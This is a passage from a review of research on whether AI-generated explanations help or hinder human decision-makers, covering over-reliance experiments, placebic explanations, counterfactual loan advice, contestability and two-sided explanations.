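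The 2026 version draws an even firmer conclusion. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, according to this version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not, even though people complied with them more. Narratives made screeners especially likely to follow the AI in rejecting an entry, including entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The paper says that narratives "suppress productive overrides", meaning that they make people less likely to reject the AI's advice when it is wrong. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, cite the new version and advise organizations to withhold an AI's rationales from people who screen ideas.

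All three versions describe the same screening exercise, so their differences come from what the researchers measured and emphasized. The narratives increased compliance but did not improve agreement with the expert panel. The panel's view is also an opinion about early-stage projects, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected entries would have succeeded.

A 2024 finding seems to conflict with the latest conclusion. In mouse-click data, screeners who engaged more with the AI's factual grounds for rejection overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a narrative. However, the researchers did not assign people to engage more. Someone who already doubts a recommendation is likely to click around for evidence against it, so the doubt may have caused the clicks.

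### Why explained advice is easier to accept

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations increase reliance, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

One reason explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. This is often sensible when the explanation comes from a person, because someone who knows a subject can usually give better reasons than someone who is guessing. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment on financial advice between peers in which explanations helped true information spread more than false information, mainly because people who were right gave richer explanations. A language model can write equally rich reasons for right and wrong answers, so the same habit misleads its users.

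The medical experiment offers some direct support. Before seeing each piece of advice, students predicted how much they would learn from it, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (complete deference). In cases where the AI turned out to be right, students who were going to get explanations predicted 0.815 on average, compared with 0.782 for the others. They had not yet read the explanation for that case, so it could not have affected their prediction. However, the difference is small, and they had read explanations for earlier cases. Marusich and colleagues also cite work in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when it explained its answers.

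If an explanation acts only as a signal, its content should hardly matter. Ellen Langer and colleagues tested this in 1978, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a photocopier. An empty reason like this is called a placebic explanation.

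In the second half of the experiment, which gets less attention, the experimenter had 20 pages to copy. Only 24% of people agreed when given the empty reason, the same as when given no reason, while 42% agreed when given the real one. People seem to have paid attention to the reason once the favor was a real inconvenience. The same may be true of AI explanations. If so, results from imaginary decisions, such as the choice of routes in the experiment by Masters and colleagues, would exaggerate how well empty explanations work on a doctor or a loan officer making a real decision.

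Malin Eiband and colleagues brought the idea to AI in 2019 with a prototype app that recommended meals. People who saw placebic explanations reported about as much trust in the app as people who saw real ones. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, and it measured reported trust, not whether people took bad advice. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a similar comparison with language models as the judges. Written explanations raised the judges' stated confidence without making them more accurate on any of five tasks, and a placebic control showed that the presence of text, not its content, caused the increase. It is not yet known whether people would respond in the same way.

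In some experiments, the content of an explanation affected how people responded to the AI. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, people seemed to rely less on extremely persuasive explanations than on neutral ones, although that difference may be due to chance. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners followed the AI more when its narratives were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The law students in the bail experiment trusted a model far less when its explanation mentioned race and gender. So people react to what an explanation says, not only to its presence, but they have trouble using it to tell right advice from wrong.

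Another proposed cause is an illusion of understanding. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until they are asked to explain it, and psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to Wright, the 2026 paper on MIT Solve argues that a fluent rationale gives people the same feeling that they understand an AI's decision. A loan officer who has read three clear sentences about an applicant's income may feel that the case needs no more thought.

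To show that this illusion causes over-reliance, an experiment would have to measure how well people think they understand the AI's decisions, how well they actually understand them, and which ones they then accept. None of the experiments above measured all three. There is also some evidence that people's understanding can improve without changing how much they rely on the AI. Marusich and colleagues describe a study in which a language model turned SHAP's numbers into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the original output in 93% of cases, and their tested understanding of the model's reasoning improved greatly, yet they agreed with the AI's decisions no more often than before. The illusion may well exist, but it is so far the least tested of these possible causes of over-reliance.

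The cost of checking has better evidence behind it. Checking an AI's advice takes effort, and people have reason to make that effort only if

chance of catching a mistake × value of correcting it > cost of checking

If an explanation makes the AI seem more competent, people will think a mistake is less likely and check less, but if it points to something they can verify quickly, checking becomes easier and they may check more. For example, a loan officer can compare "income of £30,000" with a payslip in a few seconds, but has no quick way to check a claim that missed payments lowered the score by 4 points.

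*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This is what we would expect if people weigh effort against benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues changed the benefit by rewarding accurate answers and penalizing wrong ones. Participants then asked for AI advice less, followed it less and got more answers right. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI, so a lack of incentive was only part of the reason for over-reliance.

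### Experiments that found no extra reliance

Explanations do not always make people more willing to accept advice. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task*, Cecil and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Three of the experiments compared advice with and without explanations, which were heatmaps or charts. Participants often failed to reject wrong advice, and the explanations neither reduced this over-reliance nor clearly increased it.

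In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggestion changed their prescriptions considerably, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how much they had followed them.

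In a test of software that helps nurses plan shifts, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them. Their trust in the system correlated strongly with how explainable they found it (0.71). But the explanations did not change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. From interviews alone, a researcher would have concluded that the explanations worked.

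These results limit how far one can generalize from the medical students, but they don't show that explanations are harmless. Where people already accept most wrong advice, as in personnel selection, an explanation can't raise acceptance much further. A non-significant result in a small study also doesn't rule out an effect as small as those that Khanna and colleagues measured. The type of explanation can't fully account for the differing results, since highlighted words raised acceptance of wrong answers about beer, and heatmaps had no clear effect on the choice of job candidates.

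Explanations sometimes make people reject an AI's advice more often. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which the AI's explanations highlighted either gender or features relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanations highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but did not help them judge when to rely on it.

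Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a similar response among people who acted as lenders. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalized women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know. Lenders who avoid an explanation cannot use it to question a refusal, so it does not help the applicant.

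### What the pooled results show

Reviews that combine many experiments find that explanations don't increase trust much and improve decisions even less. Atf and Lewis found only a modest correlation between explainability and trust.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but did no better than people who saw the predictions alone. There was therefore no sign that the explanations caused the improvement. Marusich and colleagues note that their result for written explanations agrees with this finding, which came from older methods based on features and rules. They also mention an exception, a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions.

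Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

Explanations can have an average effect near zero for two reasons. In the nurse-scheduling study, they may have left people's decisions unchanged. In the beer-review experiment, they changed many decisions, but the improvements and the new mistakes roughly cancelled out. A bank could not tell from overall accuracy alone which of these was happening to its loan officers. It would have to compare how many of the model's wrong refusals they accepted with and without explanations.

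## What goes wrong when people act on a misleading explanation?

A false explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, but it can also do harm when the AI's answer is right, because people learn from explanations, debug models with them and use them to plan their next application. Researchers have measured some of this harm among people who make decisions with an AI's help. They have measured developers' mistakes but not the consequences of those mistakes. Most of the harm to people turned down by a bank or a court is still inferred rather than measured.

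An explanation can be false about the case or false about the model. Suppose a bank's AI rightly recommends refusing a loan but says the applicant has just started a new job, when they have had the same job for six years. This explanation is false about the case. If the AI instead cites the applicant's low income when the postcode lowered the score, the explanation is false about the model, or unfaithful, even if the income really is low. Most experiments on decision-makers use explanations that are false about the case, but unfaithful ones are a greater danger to developers and applicants.

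### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve under one of four conditions, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the advice and explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always right. Some explanations were wrong and justified the correct advice with features of a different style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

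| | Correct with the AI present | Correct afterward, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was present, people who saw wrong explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than people who saw correct ones. The AI's advice was always right, so every mistake meant rejecting a correct answer. But people who saw wrong explanations did about as well as people who saw none, so they missed the benefit of a correct explanation but, as far as the data show, were not otherwise harmed.

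Spitzer and colleagues' direct test did not show that wrong explanations also impair people's ability to do the task alone, although that is what they conclude. The 9.2-point gap between the two explanation groups is about half a building out of six and could be due to chance. Both groups had improved since the start, by 11.2 points with wrong explanations and 13.7 with correct ones. When the AI was removed, accuracy fell by 22.7 points among people who had seen wrong explanations and by 22.5 among those who had seen only the advice.

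Only the written descriptions were significantly worse, and only compared with those from people who had seen the advice alone. This is some evidence that wrong explanations give people false ideas about a subject, but not that those people then perform worse. A study with 40 people in each group could easily have missed a drop in performance, and a 15-minute session cannot show what happens to a trainee loan officer who reads an AI's reasons every day for a year.

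In a smaller experiment, people did worse on puzzles where the AI gave the right answer for a bad reason. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with an answer and explanation from a simulated ChatGPT. Of the 13 right answers, seven came with sound explanations and six with misleading ones. One puzzle asked which word in a list did not belong. The right answer was "flowers", because the other words were all names of flowers, but the AI's explanation was that they were all colours.

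Students were significantly less accurate when the explanation was misleading, even though those puzzles were easier. Their confidence did not differ significantly. Cabitza and colleagues propose that a bad explanation makes people distrust good advice, but they also suggest that the students noticed nothing wrong, which would have left them no reason to reject the right answer. Perhaps some students followed the misleading reasoning to a different answer. The experiment cannot settle this, and the researchers call it exploratory.

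Doctors and medical students have trouble with such mismatches too. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 of them judged 80 chest X-rays each. An AI that was right 70% of the time suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, with a saliency map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, and the researchers compared the better-rated half with the rest.

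Averaged over all cases, the explanations made no significant difference. But saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9% compared with no explanation when a poor map came with correct advice or a good map came with wrong advice. Written explanations had no clear effect of this kind, apparently because people tended to agree with the AI whatever the text said. This tendency made people 6.6% more accurate with text than with a map when a correct diagnosis came with a poor explanation, but it also led them to accept wrong diagnoses. Participants thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both were equally accurate.

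The 4.9% figure therefore includes both doctors who rejected a correct diagnosis because the map was poor and doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis because the map was good, so it does not measure only the harm from wrong explanations.

A clinically correct explanation is also not necessarily faithful to the model. Suppose a model correctly reports pneumonia, but only because of a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the label. A doctor who dismissed the diagnosis on seeing it would be right that the model had relied on the wrong evidence, but the patient would still have pneumonia. More faithful explanations would not prevent this mistake and might make it more common.

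People could protect themselves if they were good at spotting faulty explanations. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) studied this with 44 cardiology residents and specialists, who read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The readers saw diagnoses from a simulated AI and explanations written by a cardiologist. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant.

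The readers rated correct explanations slightly higher than faulty ones and were somewhat more likely to change their diagnosis when the explanation was correct, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their opinion of the explanations correlated strongly (0.71) with how much they trusted the AI at the end. Residents rated the explanations higher than specialists did and also ended up trusting the AI more.

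The ECG study is weak evidence that readers cannot tell good explanations from bad. It used only 20 cases, so it could have missed a real difference. The faulty explanations also came with harder ECGs, appearing with four of the six difficult ones and none of the five simple ones. The researchers compared ratings and changes of mind, not diagnostic accuracy, so their results do not show that a faulty explanation caused anyone to misdiagnose a patient.

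### Faults that developers miss

Developers read explanations partly to find shortcuts, features that have no real connection to the answer but predict it in the training data. LIME exposed one in the newsgroup classifier, and anyone could see that the words it listed were irrelevant. In 2022, Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether explanations also reveal a shortcut that the developer has no reason to suspect.

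Researchers trained models on medical X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some of the images, they planted a text tag, a stripe or a blur that gave away the answer, so they knew what each faulty model relied on. A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can run it on images that contain the tag and check whether the explanation highlights it. But a developer who suspects nothing will look at ordinary images, which have no tag to highlight. The researchers therefore also compared the explanations of faulty and normal models on ordinary images, to find out whether anything would alert such a developer.

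The explanations were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the user did not know about, especially when the shortcut was a blur. A blur covers the whole image, so a heatmap cannot mark it in a particular place. Suppose the bank's model had learned to favour sharply scanned payslips because branches in richer areas have better scanners. The heatmap might still highlight the monthly pay figure, which would reassure the developer.

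Feature attributions also highlighted planted signals in models that did not rely on them. A developer who believed such an attribution could waste weeks trying to fix a fault the model did not have.

These experiments measured what the explanations revealed but did not test how developers acted on them. People fear that a model will pass inspection and then fail in a hospital whose X-rays have no tag, but this is an inference from the experiments. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and others, participants judging whether image models were ready for release failed to identify the faulty ones from feature attributions. The attributions did not help participants, but may not have misled them much either, because participants relied mainly on the models' predictions.

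Developers can also misread accurate plots. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied this in 2020, in working sessions with 11 data scientists and a survey of 197. The data scientists used SHAP and a simpler kind of model that can be plotted exactly, one feature at a time. The researchers had planted common problems in a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

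The jump was visible in the plots, but some participants thought up a reason for it instead of questioning the data. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse such tools. However, the study had no comparison group of data scientists without plots, so it does not show that the plots made anyone worse at finding faults.

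### Advice that does not reverse the decision

A developer who doubts an explanation can run the model again, but a loan applicant usually has to take the bank's word for it. The bank's full formula is

score = 21 + income in £1,000s − 4 × missed payments + 2 × years in the job

and the applicant with 55 points needs 60. The bank's letter states that an income of £35,000 would have been enough. The applicant finds a new job that pays £35,000 and applies again.

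| | Income | Missed payments | Years in the job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | £30,000 | 2 | 6 | 55 |
| The change described in the letter | £35,000 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Second application | £35,000 | 2 | 0 | 48 |

The second score is lower than the first because the applicant lost the 12 points for six years in the old job. An applicant in a new job would need an income of £47,000. The letter was faithful to the model, but it described a rise in income with everything else unchanged, and this applicant could get the higher income only by changing jobs.

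Advice can also fail because it is wrong about the model. Suppose the bank bases its advice on the surrogate rule that refuses anyone who earns under £35,000 and has missed a payment. Another applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has been in the job for one year. According to the rule, raising their income to £35,000 would be enough to get the loan. But at that income the model would give them 21 + 35 − 8 + 2 = 50 points, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

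Even accurate advice can go out of date. If the first applicant stays in the old job and gets the raise a year later, the score will be 62, because the extra year adds two points. That score would pass today, but it will fail if the bank has raised its pass mark to 65 by then.

These calculations show how the advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. To find that out, a lender would have to track the people it refused, learn which of them followed its advice, and record how many got a loan the next time.

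### Conclusions the explanation does not support

People can draw false conclusions from an explanation that is entirely true. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predicted disease risk. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. According to one counterfactual explanation, the model would have predicted a low risk if the person's glucose had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 30.

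Participants judged statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer from it. Some statements concerned information the explanation gave, and others information it left out. The counterfactual, for instance, gives two values that would change the prediction but does not show how important those features are compared with the others.

Only 39% of participants recognized that they could not infer the missing information from the counterfactual. This was the best result for any of the four types of explanation in the study, but guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. People who misread the explanations were more confident than those who recognized their limits. Participants most often missed the limits of the two types they understood best, a chart of feature importance and a plot of how the prediction varies with two features.

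A loan applicant could easily make the same mistake. An applicant who reads that £5,000 more in income would have been enough might conclude that the missed payments did not matter, even though a clean payment record would have raised the score to 63.

Xuan and colleagues tested people's beliefs about the model, not about causes in the world. A patient might also conclude from the counterfactual that lowering their glucose would protect them from the disease, although the counterfactual describes only how the prediction would change. That mistake seems likely, but the researchers did not measure it or track what people did after misreading an explanation.

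### Appeals that fail or never happen

Instead of applying again, an applicant can challenge the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help with this too. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice similarly thought, in its ruling on the Austrian phone contract, that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

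But an applicant can know what would have changed a decision without knowing whether the decision was justified. Learning that £35,000 would have been enough gives them no argument that £30,000 should have been. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the explanations XAI methods produce do not on their own satisfy the legal right to contest a decision. It points to other kinds of evidence, such as whether equally good models would have disagreed about the same person. An applicant has better grounds for complaint if half of those models would have accepted them than if all of them would have refused.

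*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair warning for an applicant disputing the size of an attribution, but it is too broad for one disputing the facts. If the explanation mentions missed payments that never happened, the applicant can ask the bank to correct its records, even if the attributions are rough.

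An unfaithful explanation can lead people to challenge the wrong part of a decision. If a bank's rejection letter gives income as the reason, the applicant may collect payslips and prove that the bank recorded the wrong salary, but the appeal will still fail if their postcode lowered the score.

An explanation may also discourage people from appealing. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

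People's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale when they got no explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached the recommendation. Explanations also raised their confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. Much of the increase in trust seemed to come from feeling respected by the court.

The announcement mentions no comparison between true and false explanations, or between right and wrong rulings. The study therefore shows that explanations can make people less inclined to appeal, but not whether false explanations do so more or less than true ones. The case was also imaginary, so participants had no real model to check the explanation against.

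A general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an account of the recommendation itself. This is still worrying, because a general account contains nothing about the person's own case and so cannot help anyone judge whether the court got that case wrong.

The researchers present their findings as a way to strengthen trust in courts. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia likewise found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people thought AI judges were fairer when their decisions were easier to interpret. If the rulings are right, fewer appeals save everyone time and money. But suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations lower the share who appeal from 50% to 40%. If the explanations discourage everyone equally and every justified appeal succeeds, the court will correct eight of its mistakes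 instead of ten.

It is unknown whether this happens in real courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed UK evidence and found no study of the effects on people whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. The evaluations it found asked the systems' operators how much time they saved and how satisfied they were with the output.

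## When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Under the right conditions, explanations make people better at rejecting wrong answers. The best evidence comes from maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports the five studies that *AI Watchdog* summarizes. Most of the 731 participants decided which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had nothing to gain by simply deferring to the AI.

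Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. They also got more answers right, though that analysis was unplanned. Another group received the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation.

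Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by the effort that each strategy takes. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points to someone, effort costs points, and the AI is wrong one time in five. Accepting its answer unchecked takes no effort and earns 80 points on average. If an easy maze costs 10 points of effort to solve, solving it alone earns 90, so people do that and catch the AI's mistakes without an explanation. If a hard maze costs 40, solving it earns only 60, so people accept the AI's answer. Now suppose that following a highlighted route costs 5 points, and that the person solves the maze only if the route turns out to be wrong. The average result is

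100 − 5 − 0.2 × 40 = 87

which is better than 80. But if following a written route costs 30 points, the result is 62, and accepting the answer unchecked is again the best choice.

By the same reasoning, people should check more when a right answer is worth more. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, worth ten cents, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

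These studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas a language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer that has no obvious flaw. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This result is encouraging, but a system that could highlight its own mistakes would not need a person to find them.

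### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare this to a well-known kind of problem in computer science. One such problem is to colour each dot in a set red, green or blue so that no two dots joined by a line share a colour. Finding a solution can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking once at each line.

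If people can check answers this easily, even a poor AI is useful to them. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, the person can accept its right answers and work out the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

This is better than either could do separately.

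Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to confirm where he was born. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the critic liked the film, because the critic may call it a disappointment in the next paragraph. Sometimes an explanation can confirm only one of the possible answers. A valid route through a maze proves that someone can get out, but an invalid route does not prove that there is no way out.

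Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where the explanations did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were checkable, after the results were public, so their table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of it.

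Their theory implies that explanations can help a loan officer check the facts on an application, but not the prediction that the applicant will repay. Two applicants may submit identical forms and get identical recommendations, after which one repays the loan and the other defaults. No explanation could have told the officer which recommendation was the mistake. The same is true of bail decisions and many others that depend on what someone will do.

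Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can check the answer. In a maze, for example, a valid route proves that the exit is reachable, however the AI found it. The maze studies used no real model, so the routes could not have been faithful to one, yet they still helped people.

### Words for pictures and words for arguments

The written routes failed partly because readers had to translate words back into positions on a maze. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between visual and verbal problems. The visual puzzles showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the verbal problems were logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test that Bansal and colleagues also used. Each group had 20 people, and each person solved ten problems of one kind. The AI answered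 six of the ten correctly.

For each kind of problem, one group saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and another saw the answer with the probability that the AI gave to each option.

| | With explanation | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: accepted a right answer | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Visual puzzles: corrected a wrong answer | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles: overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% |
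| Logic questions: accepted a right answer | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Logic questions: corrected a wrong answer | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions: overall accuracy | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, each group saw 80 wrong answers from the AI. People shown explanations corrected 13 of them, and people shown probabilities corrected 30. Cohen and colleagues conclude that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. Correction rates differed significantly across all the conditions, but that result does not show that these two groups differed from each other. Each group also had only 20 people, so the study suggests but does not establish that explanations made the AI's mistakes harder to correct on visual puzzles. The paper's revised title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, drops the "persuasion paradox" and emphasizes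 that different tasks call for different strategies, which summarizes the results better.

Another weakness of the comparison is that, for the visual puzzles, the two groups saw information from different models as well as in different formats. An image network produced the answers and probabilities, while a separate language model, Claude 3.7, wrote the explanations.

An earlier experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

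The logic questions give the best evidence in favour of written explanations. People who saw the AI's written explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 55.5% for those who saw an explanation by a human expert. They also did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because readers can check each step without translating it into another form. Probabilities helped little because the language model gave nearly all its answers a very high probability, whether they were right or wrong.

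About two-thirds of the 24-point gain over seeing the answer alone came from people accepting more right answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%), and one-third came from correcting more wrong ones (47.5%, up from 27.5%). The evidence for the increase in corrections is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy. It does the same for the visual puzzles. Two different measures would hardly ever produce identical statistics, so each pair probably contains a misprint. Bansal and colleagues, with about 100 people per group, earlier found that explanations of LSAT answers made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Somebody should therefore repeat the new experiment with more people before anyone relies on it.

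Neither gain came with lower satisfaction. People rated the explanations clearer than the probabilities on the logic questions (4.40 versus 3.74 out of 5), but rated the probabilities clearer on the visual puzzles (4.42 versus 3.50).

For tasks that involve images, marks on the image should be a suitable form of explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with marks to show where the problem was. The marks made emergency and internal-medicine physicians 5.66% more accurate. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could be due to chance. The non-radiologists also rated marked advice slightly higher, so here too the gain in accuracy did not appear to reduce satisfaction.

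But all the advice in this study was correct, so a physician who accepted every suggestion would have got every diagnosis right. The study therefore shows that marks can reduce under-reliance, but it doesn't show that they help people catch mistakes. Kayser and colleagues included wrong advice in their X-ray study and found that a convincing saliency map could lead people to accept it.

### Arguments for and against

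An explanation usually argues only that the AI is right. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons to think it is wrong, so the reader doesn't have to look for them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested two-sided explanations on people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were right (four were) and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

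There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
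| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but in their own figures the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. They suggest that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That may be true, but the other groups had the same kind of participants, so the obvious conclusion is that the explanations helped. Traces made people accept many more right answers and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. Only the one-sided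 argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more.

The case for two-sided explanations is stronger. People who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers and tied with the trace group for the most correct judgements. The choice between the two formats would depend on which mistake is worse. A hospital worried about wrong diagnoses would prefer the two-sided version, while a student who wanted to reject as few right answers as possible might prefer the trace. However, the paper reports no significance tests. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

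*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier fact-checking experiment in which showing people evidence on both sides of a claim made them less likely to accept a language model's wrong verdicts.

Two-sided explanations take longer to read than one-sided ones, and people like them less. Participants called them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations. They may also hinder people who don't need them. When participants said they already knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time if they saw only its answer and 61.5% if they saw both sides, although these figures rest on few responses.

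Asking people which explanation helped them would not have identified the best one. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they called the trace unhelpful.

### Explaining why the person's own choice is wrong

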